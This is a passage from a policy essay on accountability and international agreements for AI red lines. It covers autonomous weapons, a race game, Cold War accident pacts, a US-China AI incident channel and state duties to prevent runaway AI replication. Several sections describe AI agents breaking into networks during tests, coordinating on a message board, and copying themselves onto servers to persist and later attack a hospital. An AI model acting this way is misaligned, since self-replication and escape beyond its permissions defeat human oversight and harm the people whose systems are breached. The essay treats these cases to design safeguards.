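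Robert Sparrow turned the problem into an argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-flown aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. His first premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* says this idea already underlay the Lieber Code, the rules Abraham Lincoln's government commissioned for the Union army.

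Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible. The designers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they built it to make choices they couldn't foresee. The commander ordered the mission but not the bombing of those soldiers, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices are his. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Khachatryan similarly argues that, in law, an algorithm can't form an intent or stand before a court. Sparrow concludes that sending such weapons to war is wrong.

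His argument has influenced critics of these weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) count the accountability gap among the three main arguments for human control, along with the laws of war and human dignity.

### Closing the gap

The premise about control is the easiest to attack. Nobody can predict when a vicious dog will bite, but an owner who lets it loose in a playground is to blame when it does. A commander who sends an autonomous drone over a crowded town is in much the same position, even though he didn't choose whom it would hit. Sparrow could answer that this commander was reckless, and that his own example works best with a careful commander and a well-tested weapon.

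Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of using an autonomous weapon. This would be a good rule for deciding who resigns but a poor basis for sending someone to prison, because a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it. Deveraux (2026) proposes that American operators answer for the missions they authorize, which is fairer if someone has told them honestly what the weapon might do.

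Others hold the designers responsible. Michael Robillard argued in 2018 that a weapon's apparent choices are really those of the people who programmed it. That is persuasive for a program whose rules somebody wrote, but less so for a system that learned its behavior from data. Responsibility is also hard to assign when hundreds of people each contributed a little to the weapon, because each can reasonably say that their own part was harmless. It is much easier to assign to a designer who hid a known fault, and Sparrow accepts that careless designers can be to blame.

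Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do with a weapon, whichever officer was at fault, so victims have someone to claim from. This doesn't satisfy Sparrow, because a state that pays for a bombed school still can't be imprisoned for a war crime. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, argues for a mechanism that could impute accountability when the usual ways of establishing it fail.

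Governments could also ban the machines that create the gap. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and prohibited their use where people can't anticipate and limit an attack's effects as the laws of war require. If armies obeyed such rules, Matthias's second premise would rarely apply to their weapons.

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons to other engineered products. They argued that society decides how often a bridge or an aircraft may fail, and that when a well-built one fails within that limit, it is not a moral problem if no one is to blame. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that people hold each other responsible in more than one way, so when one way fails, others are still available.

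The responsibility gap is probably real but smaller than Sparrow thought. Anyone who was reckless or careless can be held responsible, so the gap covers only harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. People mostly accept such harm from ordinary machines, but they may find it harder to accept from a weapon that seems to choose its victims. John Danaher warned in 2016 that people who want to punish someone but can find nobody who deserves it may pick a scapegoat.

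### The person standing nearest

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explained how the nearest human operator may take the blame when a highly automated system fails, even if the operator could hardly have prevented the failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open.

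In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had done something wrong, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But her job was to stay alert for hours while seldom having to intervene, and the people who designed that job and removed the backup faced no charges.

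Elish's warning matters for the 2019 principle because the easiest way to retain human responsibility is to put a human next to the machine. An officer with ten seconds to approve each target formally satisfies the principle. Whether it is fair to blame him depends on practical questions that the later drafts address, such as whether he understood what was on the screen and could stop the weapon in time.

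### AI agents without a commander

The principle applies well to AI red lines when someone decides to deploy a system. The Russian-speaking hackers whom Google described in November set up agents to attack French websites and let the agents work alone. The hackers are as responsible for the break-ins as a commander is for a drone strike he ordered, however little they knew about each step.

In all such cases the principle rules out the excuse that the machine did it. California already bars defendants from using a version of this excuse in court. But the principle doesn't settle whom Australia should hold responsible for the break-in at its Medicare portal. It could be the employee who gave the agent its task, the managers who let it go online without the usual safeguards, OpenAI as a company, or the United States for failing to supervise OpenAI. Governments could apply the principle faithfully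 and still choose differently.

OpenAI didn't need to claim that its agents were responsible. Its executives said that the company had not intended the agents' actions and had responded badly, which is different from blaming the agents. When a red line is crossed through carelessness, the excuses that matter are that nobody could have known and that somebody else should have stopped it. A developer can offer either excuse without claiming that responsibility has passed to a machine.

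The principle fits tests and training runs less well. The 2019 wording is about decisions to *use* weapons, and in an army a commander orders the attack and a chain of command connects him to a minister. But nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI was using the agents against anyone. The reference to the entire life cycle helps, because it covers choices made during development. But the diplomats thought of testing mainly as a precaution, a way to learn what a weapon would do before anyone relied on it, whereas the harm from the AI agents of 2026 usually happened during testing.

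A company that had to name a human responsible for the Hugging Face attack might well start with the on-call staff who let the test continue after an alert. Blaming only them would make them a crumple zone, since according to OpenAI, other people in the company knew about the agents' message board. Investigators should first ask who had both the information and the authority to stop the test. If nobody had both, the fault lies with whoever organized the work that way.

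The principle is hardest to apply to a copy that nobody operates. Suppose a customer has an agent run a small online shop, and the agent installs a copy of itself on a second server as a backup. The customer closes the shop and forgets about the agent. The copy pays for its server by doing odd jobs online, and two years later a copy of that copy breaks into a hospital's computer network. A naval mine has no operator either, but a navy laid it there to explode, whereas no person put this copy where it is for any purpose.

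Investigators could still trace the damage to the customer who never checked, the developer who released a model capable of this, and the company that kept renting out a server without asking who the tenant was. If the principle is an instruction, at least one of them probably violated it by letting a system run where nobody could stop it. But each decision may have looked reasonable at the time. A court required to hold a human responsible would then be tempted to choose whoever is easiest to find, which could well be the customer. The hospital would be better off with a rule that settles who pays for the damage even when nobody is to blame.

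## Loss-of-control red lines as mutual safety agreements

Foreign threats, lawsuits and blame put pressure on a government from outside. On the alternative view, the government already has its own reason to fear losing control of an AI system, because its country could be among the first victims. If every state that builds such systems is in this position, a red line against losing control can work as a mutual safety agreement.

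Threats add little to a mutual safety agreement. Each party needs assurance that the others will show restraint if it does. The parties also need information about the danger, because a government that thinks the danger is small has little reason to hold back. The weakness of this view is that a government may fear falling behind more than it fears losing control of AI.

### A race between two states

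A small game with invented numbers shows when that happens. Two states each choose to race to build the most powerful AI or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. The winner of a race gets 10 and the loser gets −20, and if both race, each wins half the time. Each state that races adds an independent risk r of losing control. If either loses control, both get −90, regardless of who was ahead.

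A state that races alone keeps control with probability 1 − r, so its expected payoff is 10(1 − r) − 90r. The state that held back has an expected payoff of −20(1 − r) − 90r. If both race, both keep control with probability (1 − r)². In that case each averages −5, halfway between winning and losing, so each state's expected payoff from racing together is −5(1 − r)² − 90[1 − (1 − r)²].

| Risk r per racer | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back while the other races | Both race |
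|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −23.5 | −13.3 |
| 15% | 0 | −5 | −30.5 | −28.6 |
| 30% | 0 | −20 | −41 | −48.4 |

At 5%, racing is better for each state whatever the other does. It brings 5 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −13.3 instead of −23.5 if the other races. So both race and end up with −13.3, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to hold back is worth little because each state gains by breaking it.

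At a 15% risk, racing alone brings −5, so a state that trusts the other to hold back does best to hold back too. If it expects the other to race, racing is still slightly better. This is an assurance game, in which neither state wants to cheat but each may race out of fear that the other will. Holding back is the better choice if a state sees at least a 28% chance that the other will do the same. At a 12% risk, that threshold rises to 68%.

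At 30%, holding back is better even if the other state races. A state that believes this would hold back without an agreement, but it would badly want to convince its rival.

Racing stops being worthwhile once r passes 10% if the other side holds back, and at about 17.6% if the other side also races. These thresholds depend heavily on how bad a loss of control would be. If the harm were 900 instead of 90, they would fall to about 1.1% and 1.7%, so a government that takes the worst predictions seriously should want restraint even at a risk that sounds low.

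Each state acts on its own estimate of the risk, whether or not that estimate is accurate. Suppose one government puts r at 5% and the other at 15%. The first will race, and the second will race too because it expects this, even though it fears the result. Both will also race if each puts r at 15% but thinks the other puts it at 5%. A restraint agreement without penalties therefore depends on both states putting r above about 10% and each knowing that the other does.

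### Four accident agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements about accidents while they were arming against each other. The last agreement below is open to every country, and none of the agreements sets a penalty for violations.

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct link for emergencies, and each promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The "hotline", a teleprinter connection, was probably most useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, killing 34 of its crew. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the attack was apparently an error and that the American planes flying toward the ship were only going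 to investigate. In 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the link to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and received an explanation that he publicly called inaccurate. The hotline let each government explain its actions quickly, but it could not ensure that the explanations were true.

In the Accident Measures Agreement of September 1971, each side also promised to maintain and improve, as it saw fit, its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each would immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and would try to make the weapon harmless. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these could create such a risk, and to announce test launches that went beyond their own territory toward the other.

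Its record is hard to judge because no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. In November 1979, test data in an American warning computer looked like a full Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter after the press reported it. The agreement covered objects that a warning system detected, but arguably not an attack that existed only inside a computer. The rule on test launches has done better. A 1988 agreement extended it to launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Russia said it would keep giving notice even when it suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023.

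American and Soviet ships and planes harassed each other at sea, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, captains must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Ships that follow the other navy must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. The two navies report incidents to each other through their attachés and meet every year to review them. By a commonly cited count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to around 40 in the mid-1970s. The agreement covers only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

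The last agreement followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. If an accident causes or may cause a release of radioactive material that could affect safety in another country, the state where it happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the accident's time, place and nature, and then the data those countries need to protect people. The convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognized nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

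In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak plant, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The amounts reaching other countries were harmless, so even a government responsible for the release could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone. If the duty to notify applies only to serious accidents, the state where the accident happened gets to decide whether it was serious enough.

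These agreements show that enemies will tell each other about some accidents and change how their forces behave to avoid more, which supports part of the case for mutual safety. They are poor precedents for the other part, holding back in a race for AI, because that would be a much larger sacrifice. Nobody hoped to win anything from an accidental nuclear explosion, and a captain gave up very little by not aiming his guns at a Soviet destroyer. The Cold War arms race continued throughout.

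### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Their talks included a first session on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met later that week, and each government published its own summary. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", to hold the next exchange in November, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same but uses "super intelligence",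 or SI, where the Chinese text uses AI. Trump uses the term for AI in general, but if the difference carried over into a legal text, someone could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" excludes a break-in by a fairly ordinary agent.

Neither summary defines an incident. Bessent said in September that future talks might cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

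In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. His examples call for quite different messages. An American company whose model had been stolen might suspect China, and Washington would be unlikely to use a safety channel to tell China what it knew. Both governments would most clearly benefit from an early warning if an agent escaped by mistake.

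EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, in Bessent's description, the government whose model is involved notifies the other one. But nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel, how bad an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what either side should do after one. It is also unclear whether a victim could use the channel to ask about an intrusion it can't explain, as the 1971 agreement allowed for unexplained nuclear incidents. Allowing this would be valuable because the home state may know nothing about the incident.

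The word "serious" raises the same problem as the ruthenium cloud did. Officials called the Medicare break-in minor, so it might never have qualified as serious. Yet reports of minor incidents build trust, and the two navies reviewed theirs every year. A sensible agreement would set a low threshold for routine reports and reserve urgent alerts for agents that are still active or could do great damage.

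Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

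The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the Chinese government understands this agreement the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. But it is a red line on how states use AI, and would do nothing about an agent that escapes from a company's test.

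So by late November the two governments had publicly agreed to create a channel, but there was no public sign that it was working. Their history with crisis lines is discouraging. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to him. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both times the governments had a way to communicate, and the Chinese side chose not to use it early in the crisis.

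This is why the choice of negotiators matters. Bessent and He talk regularly, which is an advantage over a line used only in emergencies. But a trade dispute could interrupt their contact just when an AI incident occurred. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs also says that the two militaries want to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an unknown agent entered a power company's network, officials might lose time deciding whether to use the Treasury line or the military one. The simplest remedy is to let either line accept the message and pass it on.

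### Why a government might not want an agreement

The game showed that governments with different estimates of the risk may be unable to agree. They also have reasons to misstate their estimates. A state that is behind gains by frightening the leader into slowing down, and the leader gains by making its own project sound safe. Governments therefore have little reason to believe an estimate that another government announces at a summit.

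A test that the other side can run is more convincing. If Chinese researchers found that an American method for catching agents as they escape also caught their own agents, they would not have to rely on Washington's word. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could therefore help an agreement more than an exchange of opinions about the danger. The two governments don't need identical estimates. In the game, 11% and 16% are close enough, provided each government believes that the other will hold back.

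Hopes of winning are a harder problem, but even a confident state can have reason to prefer an agreement. Suppose a state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race against its rival. At a risk of 5% per racer, its expected payoff is −5.2 if both race and 0 under a reliable agreement, so it should prefer the agreement. It would rather race only if the risk per racer were below about 2%. Confidence may even help with diplomacy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks.

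The size of the prize matters far more. If winning were worth 100 instead of 10, racing alone would be worthwhile until the risk of losing control passed 52%. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance could accept nearly any estimate of the danger and still want to race. A system that its maker can't control would bring no dominance, but the game already counts that outcome as a loss. The prize is therefore smaller than it looks only if governments have overestimated what a controlled system would bring. Some probably have, but it is difficult to prove this to them.

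Each side may also suspect that the other's talk of safety is a trap. This suspicion is sensible in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state that persuades its rival to hold back and then races gets a payoff of 5 and leaves the rival with −23.5. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and officials in Beijing could easily conclude that Washington wants to protect itself while delaying China. On the US side, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

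The best approach is to begin with steps that slow nobody down. If an American AI agent is loose in a Chinese network, warning China would somewhat embarrass the United States but wouldn't change who is ahead. According to EconoTimes, Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, although he expects distrust to get in the way. Even these steps carry some risk, because engineers could also use a good test of whether a model can break out of a laboratory to train a model to do it.

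Governments may also want to keep an escape secret, because reporting it would reveal that a laboratory had built an agent capable of escaping. A government with a forbidden project would have even more to hide, as Moscow did after the anthrax leak. As with an escaped pathogen, the government could withhold the model's files and training methods and share only what others need to protect themselves, such as which servers the agent is using, what it is trying to reach and how to block it.

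Governments also have reason to keep some secrets. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that the danger could rise as the teams learned more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions and catch up. Governments should therefore share what they know about accidents and how to prevent them much more freely than details of their progress.

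### Where enforcement is still needed

Assurance that the other state will hold back isn't enough when a government underestimates the risk. If it puts the risk at 5% in the game, it will hold back only if racing carries a penalty. An expected penalty of more than 5 for racing alone would make a state hold back as long as the other does, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If others detect only half of all secret races, the penalty itself must exceed 10. An expected penalty of more than 10.2 would make holding back the better choice even for a state whose rival was racing. These penalties are small compared with the loss of 90 from losing control, so a penalty doesn't have to match the harm to be useful. The earlier model of precautions gave a less hopeful result because the penalty there had to make up for a gross underestimate of a catastrophe.

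Safer technology can increase the need for enforcement. Suppose both states are holding back when racing would give each a 15% risk of losing control, and researchers then reduce that risk to 5%. Each state would now benefit from racing alone, so without a penalty both race, and the chance that at least one loses control rises from zero to 9.75%. If both had already been racing, the same discovery would have cut that chance from about 28% to 9.75%. Safety research therefore helps during a race, but under an agreement it needs to come with better ways to detect and punish cheating.

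A third state outside the agreement can also undo it. At 15%, if the third state races, each of the other two does slightly better by racing too, even if they trust each other completely. To prevent this, they would have to bring the third state into the agreement, pay it to hold back, or deny it the computing power it needs.

The American and Chinese governments each have to enforce the agreement on their own companies, because neither can assure the other of anything its companies are free to ignore. A developer could receive most of the gain of 10 from winning while bearing only a small part of the loss of 90, so it may face the incentives of the 5% game while its government faces those of the 15% game.

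An agreement about accidents does not protect against a government that wants to attack. Such a government could use the incident channel to report a deliberate intrusion as a mistake, so reporting an incident should not by itself excuse it. If the reporting government won't stop the activity and open its records, the victim must again rely on sanctions and countermeasures.

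## Turning a ban on machine behavior into duties a government can keep

A mutual safety agreement works only if each government restrains its own laboratories, so its text has to specify what governments must do. "No AI system may copy itself without human approval" describes an event without specifying what anyone must do. International law can turn an unwanted event into two kinds of obligation. Under a duty of result, a state is in breach if the event happens. Under a duty of conduct, such as due diligence, a state must take certain steps to prevent the event, and it complies by taking them even if the event happens anyway.

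### Results and conduct

The International Court of Justice relied on this distinction in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys from Srebrenica. The court found that this was genocide but did not attribute it to Serbia. It held that the duty to prevent genocide is one of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, and it must do more if it has more influence over the likely killers. Serbia had a great deal of influence and had not shown that it tried to use it, so the court found that it had broken the duty.

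Bosnia didn't have to prove that Serbian pressure would have stopped the genocide to show that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent it. But because Bosnia couldn't prove this, the court awarded no compensation. A state harmed by a runaway AI agent might win a ruling that the home state should have inspected its laboratories, and still receive no money. The court also said that a state breaks the duty to prevent genocide only if a genocide takes place, which is the general rule for obligations to prevent an event.

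A 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining offers a better model. A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, wanted to be a sponsor but feared that it could never pay for an accident. Its concern prompted the question of what sponsors are obliged to do. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, answered that a sponsor must do its utmost to prevent violations by its company, including by passing and enforcing laws, but is not responsible for every violation. Riskier activities require more care, and the standard can rise as scientists learn more.

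The chamber also listed duties the sponsor owes directly, such as making sure the company assesses the environmental impact of its work. As with Uruguay's duty to notify Argentina about the pulp mills, a state can breach these duties before any harm occurs, and can be sure of keeping them if it tries.

### Four duties in place of one ban

Rewritten in this way, the ban on unapproved replication becomes four promises by a state:

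1. It will not order an AI system to copy itself onto computers whose owners haven't agreed, or permit anyone else to do so.
2. It will forbid developers to train or release a model above an agreed level of ability until independent experts have accepted evidence that the model is safe.
3. It will make developers contain such models, and will have any runaway copy on its territory shut down.
4. It will notify the other parties within 72 hours of an escape's discovery.

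| Duty | Who can breach it | What a breach looks like | Whether a threat could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to order or permit | Ministers, officers and licensing officials | An order or a license | Yes, because somebody decides |
| Proof of safety first | A state that doesn't require it; a developer that goes ahead without it | A training run or release with no accepted evidence on file | Yes, because complying reliably averts the penalty |
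| Contain and shut down | A developer with no working way to stop its system; a state that leaves a known copy running | A failed shutdown drill, or an ignored request for help | Partly: it can improve preparation but can't recall copies that are out of reach |
| Report in time | A developer or ministry that knows and stays silent | No notice after 72 hours | Yes, if silence costs more than confessing |

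The first duty is the closest to an ordinary red line between governments. "Permit" has to mean licensing the copying or knowingly letting it continue. If it also covered any copying a government failed to prevent, the duty would again be a duty of result. The duty also needs an exception for contained experiments, or it would outlaw the tests that show whether a model can replicate.

The second duty covers training because most of the unintended break-ins of 2026 came from tests or training runs. A rule that applied only from release would have missed them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains a workable version of this duty. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's evidence before any further training or deployment.

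Containment and shutdown can fairly be a duty of result when a state knows about a copy of a model and can reach the computer it runs on. The duty can't apply everywhere, since no state can switch off a server in another country. Developers can automate part of the work. IDAIS suggests software that shuts a model down when someone runs it outside the conditions for which the developer showed it to be safe.

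The reporting deadline should run from when the developer discovers the escape. Under the health regulations, it runs from when a ministry has finished its assessment. OpenAI's security team had a record of the Medicare break-in by 12 August, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, almost four weeks before Australia heard anything. The agreement could divide the time, with perhaps 24 hours for the company to tell its government and 48 for the government to tell the others. New York's AI safety law, which takes effect in January 2027, also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

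### Proof beforehand and penalties afterwards

The World Economic Forum council members would mostly punish forbidden uses of AI after they occur, since the law usually restricts people that way. For forbidden behaviors by AI systems, they would add requirements beforehand, such as registration, licensing and certification. The extent of these requirements would depend on how severe the harm could be and whether prevention is feasible.

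To get a certificate, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The council members also want built-in safeguards in case the argument is wrong. They think compliance should require much more engineering than a filter that blocks forbidden outputs.

Their reasoning makes sense because people can weigh a penalty in advance and an AI agent probably can't. But the type of red line is only a rough guide to whether enforcement should come before or after a violation. Letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons is a use of AI, yet punishing someone after a mistaken launch would be pointless. Severity matters more, and the council members partly accept this, because they doubt that penalties alone are enough for any high-stakes application.

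The Beijing scientists went further and put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". IDAIS mentions rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do this. Doubt about a model's safety would then count against releasing it, whereas without this rule a regulator would have to show that the model is dangerous using records that the developer holds.

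Developers would have to prove a negative, and nobody can yet prove mathematically that a large language model will never try to copy itself. The same scientists conceded six months later that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model, and they asked instead for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. If no advanced model could meet even that standard, the rule would amount to a moratorium, and governments that didn't want one would look for exceptions. According to The Future Society, experts at the London meeting in December 2025 expected governments and companies to cite national security and the race with China to claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

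A narrower, more realistic demand is for the developer to show that the model can't reach its own files and that monitors would catch an attempt to copy them. Inspectors can test these safeguards by attacking them, which is much easier than establishing what a model would try to do. But the developer can show this only while it controls the computers the model runs on.

Some critics, such as Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, would rather rely on punishment. He says politicians have lost control of companies, not of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years, whereas the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws now. He thinks prison terms for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behavior. He is right that nobody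 has to wait for a treaty, since each of the four duties could start as national law. But he expects too much of penalties, especially for an irreversible disaster.

### Built in one state, run in a second, harmful in a third

Suppose a company in state A publishes a model for anyone to download. A customer in state B runs it on rented servers to do routine office work. The model copies itself onto other servers in B, and the copies shut down a port in state C. A and B are both home states, A because the developer is there and B because the computers are there.

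C has no complaint under the first duty, because neither government ordered or permitted the copying. Its case against A depends on whether A let the company publish the model without accepted evidence of safety. If it did, A was in breach on the day of publication. But good evidence is hard to produce for a downloadable model. The company's security and monitoring don't help once the files are on someone else's computer, and users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses anything. The company would have to show that even an altered version can't spread. For the most capable models, this could amount to a ban on open release, which would be a real loss to researchers and to countries that can't build their own.

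Only B can have the servers switched off, so C should notify B first. A should make the company share whatever it knows about finding and blocking the model. B would find the copies faster if it required companies that rent out computing power to log large AI workloads, an idea from the London meeting.

B may have very few people to do this work. High-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Under the genocide judgment, B would only have to do what it could. The seabed chamber was stricter. It generally held rich and poor sponsoring states to the same duties, because companies might otherwise move to the states with the weakest rules. That danger is at least as great with software, which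 is easier to move than a mining ship. A sensible minimum for every state would be an official who can be reached at any hour and the legal power to make a hosting company disconnect a server.

The states would also have to settle who pays for the damage to the port. The seabed chamber held that when several states sponsor one mining company, each is normally liable for the whole damage. That rule would help C but be hard on A, which never agreed to answer for what happens on B's servers. It would be fairer for A to pay if it allowed the release without proof, and for B to pay if it left the copies running after C's warning. But then C could recover nothing from either if both had done everything they promised. The chamber saw the same gap in seabed mining and suggested a trust fund to cover it. An AI agreement would need a similar fund, or strict liability like the rule for satellites.

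### Whether duties of care blur the line

People who support the original ban may feel cheated by this redrafting. A ban on self-replicating AI is easy to state, but a government with four duties can respond to an escape by producing inspection reports and arguing for years about whether they were adequate. The phrase "reasonable steps" is not very clear, and the World Economic Forum council members put clarity first among the properties of a good red line.

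Some steps are still clear-cut, though. An investigator can establish whether the experts had accepted the evidence when training began, and whether the notice arrived within 72 hours, without deciding how careful anyone was or what the AI system was trying to do. The original ban was also less clear than it looked, since it didn't specify whose approval counts.

Developers can comply with a clear rule without serving its purpose, for example by submitting a poor test on time. A reporting deadline can even reward a company for never checking its records, because it then has nothing to report. A 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks that OpenAI took to discover the Medicare break-in. If another clear rule had required developers to review every agent's records within 30 days, a competent review would have found the break-in more than three weeks earlier.

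Deciding whether the containment or the evidence was good enough will always take judgment, and the answer will change as models improve. So fixed penalties should apply to missing evidence, unreviewed records and late reports, while technical experts judge the quality of the work. A government can then know in advance which failures will bring a penalty, even if it can't know whether its precautions will work.

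### What governments have endorsed

Three international texts from the autumn of 2026 contain parts of these duties. In September, 22 leaders signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, which is given in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (Haber, 2026) reports that the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. At a summit in Bridgetown two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, issued a call for a multilateral framework on AI risk.

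| Duty | Norwegian and Finnish appeal | Paris Call | Bridgetown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to order or permit | Only a general demand for human control | None reported | None reported |
| Proof of safety first | Compulsory tests before deployment, with independent evaluation | Independent evaluation, including for loss of control | Common testing and independent evaluation |
| Contain and shut down | No specific duty | Developers will set up ways to interrupt their models | None reported |
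| Report in time | Shared reporting of serious incidents, no deadline | Early warning and incident notices, no reported deadline | Cross-border reporting of serious incidents, no reported deadline |

The Paris Call goes furthest. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the Call's signatories will also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common public database. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. State C would need that clarification of liability, but so far governments have only promised to work on it.

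Independent evaluation, which appears in all three texts, is a weaker requirement than proof of safety. A developer can let evaluators test a model, receive a worrying result and release it anyway, unless somebody has the power to block the release. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal also calls for tests before deployment, and that wording might not cover a laboratory's own test runs.

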